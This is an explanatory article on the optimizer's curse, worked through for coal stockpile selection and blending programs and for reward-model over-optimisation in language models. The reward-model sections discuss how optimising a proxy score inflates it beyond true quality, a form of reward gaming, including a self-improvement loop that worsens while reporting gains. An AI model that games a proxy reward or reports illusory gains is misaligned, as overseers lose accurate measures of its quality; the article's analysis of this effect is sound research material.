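# The optimizer's curse in coal blending and in reward-model over-optimisation

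## What the optimizer's curse predicts

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which the option chosen from several for having the best estimate turns out, on average, worse than estimated. It arises when the estimates are imperfect, even if none of them is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, though the mining engineer Danie Krige had encountered it in South African gold mines half a century earlier. Developers of language models face what looks like a similar problem. When they tune a model to score well on an automatic measure of quality, the score keeps rising while true quality lags and then falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Researchers disagree about how much of that pattern the curse explains.

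A coal buyer is choosing among ten stockpiles and wants the one with the least ash, the mineral residue left when coal burns, stated as a percentage of mass. A crew takes a few scoops from each pile, a laboratory burns them and weighs what remains, and the buyer orders the pile with the lowest reading. Because the scoops are a tiny part of the pile, each reading is an estimate of the whole pile's true ash content. In practice, buyers often mix several coals using a linear program, which finds the cheapest or best mix when cost and limits are all weighted sums, but choosing a single pile is enough to produce the optimizer's curse.

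Suppose a language model writes ten responses to the same question. A second model, the reward model, scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. The score is the estimate, and the true value is how good a careful human judge would find the response. In both cases, the choice depends only on the estimates.

### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each is right on average. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, but its true value is zero. The average gap is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows more slowly as options are added, because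 each new estimate is less likely to beat the highest so far.

The shortfall is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. A short argument in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the average shortfall is never negative if each estimate is unbiased, whatever the shape of the errors. In this argument, the winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The shortfall is therefore at least as large as the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value. That difference averages zero because the best option's estimate is unbiased, so the shortfall averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the winner is always the best option.

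The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, with the same noise as before, the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time, and the shortfall falls from 0.85 to 0.54. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, it falls to 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction after a reader found a fault in the simulation behind the original article. The original figures of 0.22 and 0.05 made the shortfall look much too small.

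The optimizer's curse also shrinks when estimates share errors, because only errors that differ between options contribute to it. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then pick a high one. If the two errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the average shortfall disappears. Similarly, if a laboratory balance reads every sample half a point low, the buyer will misjudge all the coal on offer, but the error will not favour one pile over another.

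### The general case

If the true values of N options follow a normal distribution with variance τ², and each estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ², then the estimates have variance s² = τ² + σ². The reliability, λ = τ²/s², is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between the options. It is 1 when the estimates are perfect and 0 when the options all have the same true value.

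We also need m_N, the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals N∫xΦ(x)^(N−1)φ(x)dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x, and a computer can evaluate the integral for any N, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains. Since the estimates have standard deviation s, the winner's estimate exceeds the mean estimate by s·m_N on average.

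How much of that lead is real? With normal true values and normal errors, an option whose estimate stands a distance x above the average has a true value that stands, on average, λx above it. The rest of the lead is luck. This holds at every level of the estimate, and the choice uses nothing but the estimates, so it holds for the winner as well. The winner's true value therefore exceeds the average by λ·s·m_N, and the shortfall is what remains:

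shortfall = (1 − λ)·s·m_N

Setting λ to 0, s to 1 and N to 3 gives back the 0.85 of the first example.

The signs are reversed for ash because the buyer wants the lowest reading. Suppose ten stockpiles come from a region where ash averages 12%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between piles, and sampling adds an error of the same size. Then s is 1.41 and λ is 0.5. The lowest of the ten readings will average 9.8%, while the true ash content of the chosen pile will average 10.9%. The buyer does better than by picking at random, but on average the coal contains 1.1 percentage points more ash than the reading indicated. The results for other amounts of noise and numbers of piles are below, in percentage points of ash.

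| Stockpiles (N) | Sampling error (σ) | Reliability (λ) | Best reading, below average | Its true ash, below average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Noisier sampling and a larger choice of piles both widen the shortfall between the best pile's reading and its true quality. Noisier sampling raises the best reading but leaves the buyer with worse coal, whereas sampling more piles improves both the reading and the coal. A buyer who samples a thousand piles is more disappointed than one who samples ten, but gets better coal. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the problem is the optimistic forecast, and that the decision itself may be sound.

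The formula is standard, and recent papers on machine learning restate it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the shortfall in an equivalent form, √(V(1−λ))·m_N, where V is the variance of the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive it for language models that rewrite their own instructions, and test it. Their models proposed four rewrites at a time. Hu and Tang picked the best on one set of test questions, measured what share of its lead over the other rewrites survived on different questions, and compared that with the share the formula implies. Across nine settings the two differed by 0.064 on average. With only 16 questions to choose on, the winning rewrite kept between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead. The formula overestimated the surviving share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because a normal distribution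 makes such extremes too rare.

True value rises with N in this model because all the options come from one population and carry the same amount of noise. If either condition fails, selection can do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example of unequal noise in the essay *Goodhart's Curse*. Five options are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2; five more are each worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad five about nine times in ten. Hu and Tang describe a case in which the population is the problem. A system repeatedly compares its current instructions with new proposals and switches whenever one scores higher. If every proposal is actually slightly worse than what it would replace, the system gets steadily worse while each switch registers as a gain. This can happen even when the noise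 is normally distributed and independent, because the system repeatedly draws replacements from a pool of inferior options instead of choosing once among many.

### Shrinkage

If a known fraction of the winner's lead is luck, the buyer can take it off in advance. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

corrected estimate = average + λ·(estimate − average)

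In the stockpile example, the correction raises a reading of 9.8% to 10.9%, which is what the pile will average. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction and call it "disciplined skepticism".

The correction works because the corrected estimate is the average true ash of all piles that give a particular reading. An unbiased reading is right on average across all the samples a crew might take from one pile, but the buyer knows the reading and has to estimate the pile's true ash. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's article, sets out the proof that once the buyer has all the readings, each corrected estimate equals the expected true value of its pile. This therefore holds for whichever pile the buyer chooses, however the choice depends on the readings.

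All this depends on the prior, the buyer's assumption about how true values are spread before any sampling. A buyer who believes that piles differ more than they do will shrink the readings too little, and some of the shortfall will remain. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is to estimate them from the readings, by subtracting the variance that sampling error is known to cause from the total variance and treating the remainder as τ². Hu and Tang did this with their rewritten instructions. When 16 questions decided the choice, the winners' measured lead was 5.0 percentage points too high on average, and shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the truth. Results varied a good deal between runs, because the reliability estimated from any single run was imprecise. Yudkowsky worries more generally that a search over enough options will find flaws in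 the prior, just as it finds flaws in the estimates.

When all the options share one average and one reliability, shrinkage moves every estimate towards that average by the same proportion. The forecast for the best option becomes more modest, but the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change when reliability differs. Suppose one pile reads 9.5% from a careless sample with λ of 0.2, and another reads 10.5% from a careful one with λ of 0.8. If the average is 12%, the estimates become 11.5% and 10.8%, so the buyer should take the second pile. Different priors can have the same effect. With λ of 0.5 for both, a reading of 10.0% from a mine that averages 13% becomes 11.5%, while a reading of 10.4% from a mine that averages 11% becomes 10.7%. In cases like these, a correct prior improves the choice as well as the forecast.

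### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

In reward modelling, the measurements come from a trained model instead of a laboratory. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then adapt a language model to output a single score and train it to give preferred responses higher scores. In the usual version, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's.

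*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the two main ways developers use the scores. In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This is the stockpile choice with n in place of N. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model in many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over all the responses it might write.

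Reinforcement learning has no list of options to choose from, so it has no N. Researchers instead measure how strongly it has optimised the score by how far the policy has moved from where it started, usually using the KL divergence. To calculate the KL divergence, they take the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, then average over the responses the new policy writes. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.4 for ten responses and 5.9 for a thousand.

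Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if rewards follow a normal distribution under the starting policy, a new policy at KL divergence K from it can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to that limit when it selects directly on a normally distributed quantity. For ten responses the limit is 1.67 and m_N is 1.54; for a thousand they are 3.44 and 3.24. So where the curse applies to a reward model, the score and the true value should both rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

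Testing this prediction requires a true value for comparison, and human judgments are expensive. Experimenters therefore often use a large reward model in place of the human judge. They call its score the gold reward and use it to label comparisons. They then train a second model on those labels and call its score the proxy reward. Finally, they optimise the proxy reward and measure how the gold reward changes.

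### Two views of over-optimisation

Writers on AI usually discuss the gap between a measure and its purpose as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it does in ordinary cases. In the causal kind, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as a teacher does by changing the grades instead of the teaching. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure for their own purposes, as in the story of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

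The regressional kind of Goodhart's law is the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise, the same set-up as in the stockpile example.

On one view, over-optimisation is an instance of the optimizer's curse. In an essay that points towards this view, Yudkowsky combines the curse with Goodhart's law and argues that a powerful optimiser will select options that its measure overrates. The options need not be listed explicitly, because a training method that raises the score step by step also searches implicitly. From their experiments, Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward model resembles a "surprisingly simple selection task", choosing among independent normal variables on the basis of noisy preferences. If they are right, a developer could forecast the results of training from the noise and the amount of selection, much as a coal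 buyer forecasts ash.

Gao and colleagues give the main reason for thinking that the curse explains only part of over-optimisation. They take a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent normal noise and derive the same straight line as above, with expected gold reward rising by a fixed fraction of every rise in the proxy. That line has no peak, but in their experiments the gold reward peaked and then fell, so they infer that either the noise was of a different kind or another Goodhart effect was at work. Arbuzov applies the formula only to the "regressional part" of best-of-n over-optimisation. Yudkowsky concedes that taking the highest measure remains the best strategy when measure and goal are jointly normal, and that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the worse outcome.

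Much of the disagreement involves two things that are easy to confuse. The shortfall is the amount by which the estimated value of the chosen option exceeds its true value, while a downturn is a fall in true value as selection or training continues. The shortfall can grow without limit while true value keeps improving. In the table, with the sampling error held at 1, the shortfall and true value both rise from 1.09 points with 10 piles to 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. A widening gap between proxy and gold is therefore evidence for the curse, but it cannot show that the curse is the only cause. A downturn shows that at least one assumption of the simple model has failed.

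### Five predictions

The simple model yields five predictions for coal, for reward models and for any other choice among noisy estimates.

1. A shortfall appears. Averaged over many choices, the chosen option is worse than its estimate, even though the estimates of all the options taken together show no bias.

2. The shortfall grows with the noise and with the number of options. The growth with number is slow: going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles the shortfall.

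3. With normal errors that are independent of the true values and equal in spread, true value keeps rising as the number of options grows, and never turns down. It rises by the fraction λ of whatever the best estimate gains, so a plot of one against the other is a straight line.

4. A fresh, independent measurement of the winner is unbiased. The buyer who sends a second crew to the chosen pile gets a fair reading, because luck in the first sample has no bearing on the second. Any one such reading is still noisy; in Hu and Tang's experiments a check on 64 new questions removed the average bias but typically missed by about 6 points. The new reading must also measure the winner itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when the estimates come from a fitted model of the wrong form, splitting the data into separate samples can leave the curse in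 place.

5. Shrinkage corrects the winner's estimate if the prior is right. It changes which option wins only when the options differ in noise or in prior, so for ten responses with equally reliable scores and a common prior it would lower the forecast and return the same response.

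## A coal blend chosen by linear programming

Large users of coal often mix several kinds and must decide how much of each to buy. Power stations, for example, add cheap high-ash coal to better coal because this lowers the cost of generation without harming the boiler's thermal performance (IEA Clean Coal Centre, *Blending of coals to meet power station requirements*, 2014). How much cheap coal a blend can take depends on the ash content of each coal, which the buyer knows only from samples.

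### The blending program

Suppose N coals are on offer. Let x_i be the share of coal i in the blend, c_i its price per tonne, â_i its ash reading, and L the most ash the buyer will accept. The linear program (LP) is:

minimise Σ c_i·x_i

subject to Σ x_i = 1

Σ â_i·x_i ≤ L

x_i ≥ 0 for every coal

The first line is the price of a tonne of the blend. The constraints make the shares add up to one, keep the weighted average of the ash readings at or below the limit, and rule out negative shares. If a_i is the true ash content of coal i, the blend will contain Σ x_i·(a_i − â_i) more ash than the program reports. This difference, the blend's shortfall, is the sum of the errors in the readings, each weighted by that coal's share.

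Coal companies have solved problems like this for decades. Van Drew and Maurer solved one on an Apple II in *A Coal Preparation and Blending Technique Based on Linear Programming* (1987). Linear programming on desktop computers was common by the time Mateer published *Coal Blending for Sulfur Compliance* (1994), but many mine sites use rules of thumb or control algorithms instead, according to the review *Coal Blending* (2014).

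Practical versions have more constraints. Mateer discusses a limit of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, under which the permitted percentage of sulfur rises with the heat content of the blend. An error in either measurement can put the blend over the limit. Das and Ragunathan (2015) point out that buyers specify 15 to 20 properties, many of which do not blend as weighted averages, so a linear program is inadequate. Ash is one of the simpler properties, because the residue from a mixture is roughly the sum of the residues from its parts.

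The solution to a blending LP usually contains few coals. With one ash limit and the requirement that shares add up to one, there is always a cheapest blend with at most two coals. Suppose a blend contains three. The buyer can adjust the three shares without changing their total or the blend's ash reading. Cost is a weighted sum of the shares, so it changes at a constant rate during this adjustment, and in one of the two possible directions it does not rise. The buyer can keep going in that direction until a share reaches zero, which leaves two coals at no extra cost. Each further limit that binds can add one more coal.

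*Using Column Generation to Solve an Industrial Mixing Problem* (De Wolf, 2003) describes a Belgian coke producer with five plants. The producer could buy 16 coals, and its customers set limits on ash, sulfur and other properties. De Wolf's method generated mixes of three to five coals, although four of the plants could feed eight at once. This was partly because each coal used had to make up a minimum share of the mix, from 5% to 15% depending on the plant.

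A blend of few coals has a larger error because independent errors partly cancel in a mixture, and they cancel less when fewer coals are mixed. If k piles have equal shares and each reading has a standard error of σ, the standard error of the blend is σ/√k, which is σ/2 for four coals and σ/4 for sixteen.

### From stockpile to reading

World Coal's trade article *Coal sampling and analysis* explains that payment for coal depends on its measured properties. *Coal and coke* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the basic procedure for sampling by hand. A crew takes portions of coal, called increments, from positions spread over the whole lot and combines them into a sample. Technicians then crush, mix and divide the sample and discard part of it, usually in at least two rounds, until they have a powder that passes a sieve with openings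 of 0.212 millimetres. The laboratory analyses about one gram of this powder to get a reading for thousands of tonnes of coal.

Random errors enter at every stage. ISO's *Coal and coke* (2025), which covers machine sampling of wagons, ships and stockpiles, combines them in one formula:

P = 2·√((V_I/n + V_PT)/m)

The terms are:

- P is the precision of the reading, in percentage points of ash. It equals two standard errors, so about 95% of readings fall within P of the true value if there is no bias.
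- V_I is the variance between individual increments, which mostly reflects how uneven the coal is.
- n is the number of increments in each sub-lot, a part of the lot with its own sample and analysis.
- V_PT is the variance that preparation and testing add to each sample.
- m is the number of sub-lots. The reading for the lot is the average of their results.

The noise σ in the model of the optimizer's curse is therefore the standard error, P/2. Buyer and seller normally agree on P. If they have not, ISO's default is a tenth of the ash content, up to a maximum of one percentage point. P is then 0.8 and σ is 0.4 for coal with 8% ash, while P is 1 and σ is 0.5 for coal with 14% ash.

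When the variances haven't been measured, ISO suggests starting with V_I = 5 for unwashed or blended coal, V_I = 3 for washed coal, and V_PT = 0.2. A standard error of 0.5 corresponds to a variance of 0.25, and preparing and testing a single sample contributes 0.2 of it. That leaves 0.05 for sampling, which requires 100 increments of unwashed coal. If the crew divides the lot into two sub-lots and the laboratory analyses each, 17 increments from each are enough.

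Higher precision soon requires much more sampling and analysis. ISO's *Hard coal and coke* (2016), the previous edition of the standard, gives an example in which a customer wants a precision of 0.5 points, or a standard error of 0.25, for 8,000 tonnes of blended coal. With two sub-lots, the formula gives a negative number of increments because laboratory error alone exceeds the target. The solution is five sub-lots of 50 increments each. Halving the standard error thus raises the work from 34 increments and two analyses to 250 increments and five analyses.

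The formula is an approximation. ISO's *Coal and coke* (2025), which derives it, acknowledges that coal quality doesn't vary entirely at random within a lot and that readings don't exactly follow a normal distribution. Coal on a conveyor belt tends to resemble the coal next to it, which can make readings more precise than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out bias. ISO requires separate tests for bias in machine sampling and warns that sampling a standing pile by hand does not give a representative sample.

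A shared bias can push a blend over an ash limit, even though it favours no single pile. If a laboratory measures the ash in every coal half a percentage point too low, a blend measured at 11.5% will contain 12%.

In a worked example from the same volume, ten samples of a single lot gave ash readings between 15.3% and 18.0%, with an average of 16.5% and a standard deviation of 0.80. If these had been readings from ten equally good piles, a buyer looking for the least ash would have picked the one that read 15.3%, which is 1.2 points below the average. For ten options of equal true value, the expected gap from the optimizer's curse is 1.54 × 0.80, or 1.23 points. The match is this close partly by luck, since a single set of ten could easily have given a gap several tenths of a point larger or smaller.

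### When the ash limit binds

A constructed example shows how such errors affect a blend. A buyer can get clean coal, known to contain 10% ash, for $100 a tonne. Five other piles cost $80 a tonne and all contain 14% ash, though the buyer doesn't know this. Each pile's ash reading has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, ISO's default for such coal, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The blend may contain at most 11.5% ash.

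With perfect information, the best blend would be 37.5% cheap coal and 62.5% clean coal. It would cost $92.50 a tonne and contain exactly 11.5% ash.

For ash content, the program has only the readings. The five cheap piles cost the same, so it takes all its cheap coal from the one with the lowest reading, which can make up the largest share of the blend. The lowest of five readings averages 13.42%. At that reading, the program makes cheap coal 43.9% of the blend and reports a cost of $91.23 and an ash content of exactly 11.5%. The cost is right, but the blend actually contains about 11.75% ash, because the reading for that 43.9% was 0.58 points too low.

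The blend meets the limit only if the lowest reading is at least 14%, which requires all five readings to err on the high side. The chance of that is 1 in 32. If the buyer had picked one of the five piles without looking at the readings and then run the program with that pile's reading, the chance of meeting the limit would have been 1 in 2.

Two effects make a breach likely. The first would occur even without a choice of piles. Cheap coal saves money, so the program adds it until the blend reads exactly 11.5%, and the blend then breaches the limit if that reading is too low. Animal feed manufacturers, who often choose ingredients with a linear program, have the same problem. The Poultry Site's *Estimating Crude Protein Variability and Savings of Broiler Feeds Using Microsoft Excel* puts the chance that a batch meets its nutrient requirements at only 50%. The second effect is the optimizer's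 curse, which raises the chance of a breach from 1 in 2 to 31 in 32 because the program picks the cheap pile for its low reading.

The table below gives the results for other numbers of cheap piles, with each blend calculated at the average value of the lowest reading.

| Cheap piles | Lowest reading | Share of cheap coal | Cost per tonne | Ash delivered | Chance of meeting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
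| 1 | 14.00% | 37.5% | $92.50 | 11.50% | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 13.72% | 40.3% | $91.94 | 11.61% | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 13.42% | 43.9% | $91.23 | 11.75% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 13.23% | 46.4% | $90.71 | 11.86% | 1 in 1,024 |

The coal gets worse as the number of piles grows, even though the errors are normal, independent and equal in spread. In the simple model of the optimizer's curse, true value never falls under those conditions. The results differ because the simple model selects for low ash, while this program minimises cost and only has to keep ash within a limit. Whenever a pile's ash reading improves, the program uses the apparent improvement to add more cheap coal. If the improvement isn't real, the blend ends up with more ash.

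The example is deliberately severe because the cheap piles are identical, so every difference between their readings is noise. Suppose instead that the piles' true ash content varies around an average of 14% with a standard deviation of one point, so that the reliability λ is 0.8. The lowest reading then averages 12.70%, while the true ash content of that pile averages 12.96%. At those values, the program makes cheap coal 55.6% of the blend, which contains 11.64% ash. The blend exceeds the ash limit by less than before, but still does so about seven times in ten.

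Mixing all five cheap piles in equal parts and using the average of their readings would help, because the buyer would no longer be selecting a favourable reading. The blend would still exceed the limit half the time, but typically by less than a tenth of a point. The program doesn't do this because, according to the readings, adding coal from the other four piles to the one with the lowest reading would raise the ash content without lowering the price.

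Optimised plans also break limits in other fields when the data contain errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 standard test problems and found that small data errors could make an optimal solution violate its constraints badly. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes the same problem with constraints supplied by a machine-learning model, where solutions that satisfy the model frequently violate the real limits. Neither result isolates the optimizer's curse, because errors can push a plan that sits exactly on a limit past it even if nobody selected for those errors.

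### Limits with room to spare

If a limit doesn't bind, an error in the readings causes a breach only when it exceeds the slack. De Wolf's coke producer had both binding and non-binding limits. Coke contains a higher percentage of ash than the coal that goes into it, by a factor of 1.32 in De Wolf's model, and customers accepted at most 9.5% or 10% ash in the coke.

In the first round of De Wolf's calculations, the January mix for one plant contained three coals. Based on the ash contents De Wolf lists, the coke would have contained 8.1% ash, well below even the stricter limit. The margin was about 1.1 percentage points when converted back to coal. If each coal had been sampled to ISO's default precision, the standard error of the mix would have been about 0.18 points, so sampling error would have been extremely unlikely to cause a breach. Requirements other than the ash limits, including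 a minimum share of coal with little volatile matter, determined that mix.

At another plant, the same round produced a mix of five coals whose coke would have contained 10.0% ash, exactly the limit for that plant's customers. De Wolf treats the ash contents as known. If they were unbiased readings, the mix would have had at least an even chance of breaking the limit, and the more the program had favoured coals with low readings, the higher that chance would have been.

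An error in a property that neither binds nor affects the cost therefore does little harm unless it is large. The readings that determine the blend matter most, and the program favours coals that look better on these readings than they really are.

### Piles with poor samples

So far every reading has been equally precise. In practice, one pile's reading may be based on a hundred increments and another's on only a handful. A poor sample is as likely to make a pile look worse as better. If the reading is too high, the program leaves the pile out and the error doesn't affect the blend, but if it is too low, the program may buy a great deal of that pile. Selection favours large errors that make an option look better, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, and these errors are more common where measurement is poor.

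Suppose one of the five cheap piles in the example is poorly sampled, so that its reading has a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 0.5. All five piles still contain 14% ash. The poorly sampled pile now has the lowest reading about 37% of the time, compared with 20% if all the samples were equally good. When it does, its reading averages 12.5%. At that reading, the program makes it 60% of the blend, which then actually contains 12.4% ash, nearly a point over the limit.

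So the program picks the poorly sampled pile too often, and when it does, it buys too much of it. It would buy too much on average even if there were only one cheap pile. The share of cheap coal is 1.5 divided by the difference between the pile's ash reading and 10%, so a reading one point too low raises the share from 37.5% to 50%, while a reading one point too high lowers it only to 30%. With one cheap pile and a standard error of 0.5, the blend averages 11.52% ash instead of 11.5%. This excess is tiny, but it grows roughly with the square of the standard error.

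### Mixing when ash is the objective

A buyer may instead want the cleanest coal at a given price. The ash readings then move from the constraints to the objective, and the program minimises Σ â_i·x_i. The optimizer's curse now affects the objective, a case that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) analyses.

In a second constructed example, ten piles cost the same. Their true ash content averages 12% with a standard deviation of one point, and each reading has a standard error of 0.5, so λ is 0.8. This value seems plausible from ISO's figures. In one ISO example, technicians analyse ten pairs of duplicate samples of the same kind of coal. Comparing the variation between pairs with the variation within them gives a reliability of about 0.92, or 0.80 without one pair that had unusually low ash.

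Without other constraints, the program selects only the pile with the lowest reading. This is the same as the earlier choice among ten stockpiles, where the selected pile's reading averages 10.28% and its actual content averages 10.62%.

Suppose that no pile may supply more than a quarter of the blend, perhaps because none is large enough. The program then takes a quarter from each of the four piles with the lowest readings. The blend reads 11.00% on average and delivers 11.20%, a shortfall of 0.20 percentage points. The table compares this cap with others.

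| Largest share per pile | Piles used | Ash promised | Ash delivered | Shortfall | Chance of being worse than promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 10.28% | 10.62% | 0.34 | 77% |
| One half | 2 | 10.58% | 10.86% | 0.28 | 80% |
| One quarter | 4 | 11.00% | 11.20% | 0.20 | 80% |
| One tenth | 10 | 12.00% | 12.00% | 0 | 50% |

Mixing reduces the average shortfall because the buyer has to include piles with less extreme readings. The fourth-lowest reading of ten is only moderately below the average, so luck contributes less to it than to the lowest. The shortfall is still the fraction 1 − λ of the apparent lead over the average pile, but mixing reduces that lead from 1.72 points with one pile to 1.00 with four. If the buyer mixes all ten piles in equal shares, there is no selection and the shortfall disappears.

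The chance of disappointment is nearly the same for one pile as for four, because mixing reduces the spread of outcomes as well as the typical shortfall. For a given set of readings, the standard deviation of the true ash around its expected value is 0.45 points for the single pile and 0.22 for the four-pile blend. With the smaller spread, luck is less likely to offset a shortfall of a given size. A buyer who mixes four piles will therefore still be disappointed about four times in five, though usually by less than a buyer of a single pile.

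The four-pile blend contains 0.58 points more ash than the single pile, because the second, third and fourth choices really are worse on average. The single pile is therefore still the better purchase for a buyer who cares only about average ash, even though it has the larger shortfall.

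## Safety margins in coal blending

The standard way to guard against breaching an ash limit is to aim below it by a margin that depends on how uncertain the readings are. Operations researchers call this a chance constraint because it caps the probability of a breach instead of treating the readings as exact. The method dates from a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper, according to *Optimal blending under general uncertainties* (Yang, 2023).

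### The chance constraint

Let σ_i be the standard error of coal i's ash reading. If the errors are independent and normal, the blend's reading has a standard error of √(Σ σ_i²·x_i²), and the ash limit becomes:

Σ â_i·x_i + z·√(Σ σ_i²·x_i²) ≤ L

The multiplier z sets the confidence level. It is 1.645 for 95% confidence, because a normal error falls more than 1.645 standard errors below zero 5% of the time. If the buyer fixes the shares in advance, the true ash content will exceed the left-hand side one time in twenty. When the errors of two coals are correlated, the sum under the root also includes 2·x_i·x_j times the covariance of those errors.

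The square root makes the program nonlinear, but the problem stays convex for z above zero, and standard software can solve it. Meeting several limits at once with a given confidence is harder. Yang divides the permitted risk among the limits, which works because the chance of breaking at least one cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. A buyer who wants 95% confidence on ash and sulfur together can allow a 2.5% risk for each, which raises z to 1.96. Many properties have natural upper and lower bounds or lopsided distributions, so Yang also replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with weighted mixtures of normals.

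### Power stations and coking coal

Shih and Frey (1995) applied chance constraints to coal-fired power stations that blend coals to cut sulfur emissions. Their illustrative model treats sulfur, ash and heating value as normal random variables. Its four objectives are a low average and a low standard deviation for both cost and sulfur emissions. The cost covers buying the coal, disposing of the ash, removing sulfur and switching fuels. One chance constraint caps the probability of exceeding the sulfur standard. A planner can use the model to weigh a cheaper blend against a more predictable one, a tradeoff that a program with fixed coal properties cannot show.

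Mines face the same problem before the coal is mined. Jeuken, Forbes and Kearney (2019), in *Optimal blending strategy for coking coal given geological uncertainty*, plan which blocks of coal to feed into a processing plant, and in what order. Geologists estimate each block's properties from nearby drill holes by kriging, an interpolation method that also gives the error variance of each estimate. Jeuken and colleagues include that variance in the constraints. They report that this can add "many millions of dollars" to the value of a typical operation through changes to the feed order alone. The journal version, *Optimal blending strategies for coking coal using chance constraints* (2020), uses data from the mining company BHP and makes the more modest claim that the method lowers the risk of breaching specifications with no loss of revenue. Both results come from modelled case studies, so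 they do not show how often delivered coal met its specification.

In later work, *Optimal Ore Blending Given Geological Uncertainty*, Jeuken and Forbes adapt the approach to skewed errors, which are common in copper and iron ore. *The value of drilling* (Jeuken and Forbes, 2025), a coal case study, finds that reducing the variance of high-quality blocks improves blends and profits more than reducing the variance of low-quality blocks. The optimizer's curse suggests one reason to examine high-quality blocks more closely. The program is most likely to use blocks that seem good, and the estimates for those blocks are the most likely to overstate their quality.

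### From 95% to 77%

A chance constraint treats each reading as the centre of the range in which the true value probably lies. That is reasonable for a pile chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because its reading was low.

In the earlier example, five cheap piles each contain 14% ash, each reading has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the buyer dilutes the cheap coal with clean coal of 10% ash to keep the blend's ash at or below 11.5%. The simplest way to add a margin is to raise every cheap pile's reading by 1.645 × 0.5, or 0.82 points, and run the linear program as before.

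Suppose first that the buyer picks a pile without looking at the readings. The program then sets the share of cheap coal to 1.5/(reading + 0.82 − 10). At a reading of 14%, the share is 31.1%, and the blend costs $93.78 a tonne and contains 11.24% ash. The blend can hold up to 37.5% cheap coal without a breach. The program exceeds that share only if the reading plus the margin is below 14%, so the reading must be below 13.18%. A reading that low is more than 1.645 standard errors too low, which has a 5% chance, so the buyer gets the intended 95% compliance.

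Adding 0.82 to all five readings leaves their order unchanged, so when the program chooses a pile, it still takes the one with the lowest reading. The blend breaks the limit if that reading is below 13.18%. The chance that all five readings are at least 13.18% is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so breaches rise from one blend in twenty to more than one in five. With ten cheap piles, compliance falls to 60%, and with fifty it falls to 8%.

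The problem is hard to see in the average blend. At the average lowest reading of 13.42%, the program makes cheap coal 35.4% of the blend, which costs $92.93 and contains 11.41% ash, still within the limit. A buyer who used ISO's precision figure of one point as the margin would do better, complying 97.7% of the time with a single pile and 89% of the time with the lowest of five.

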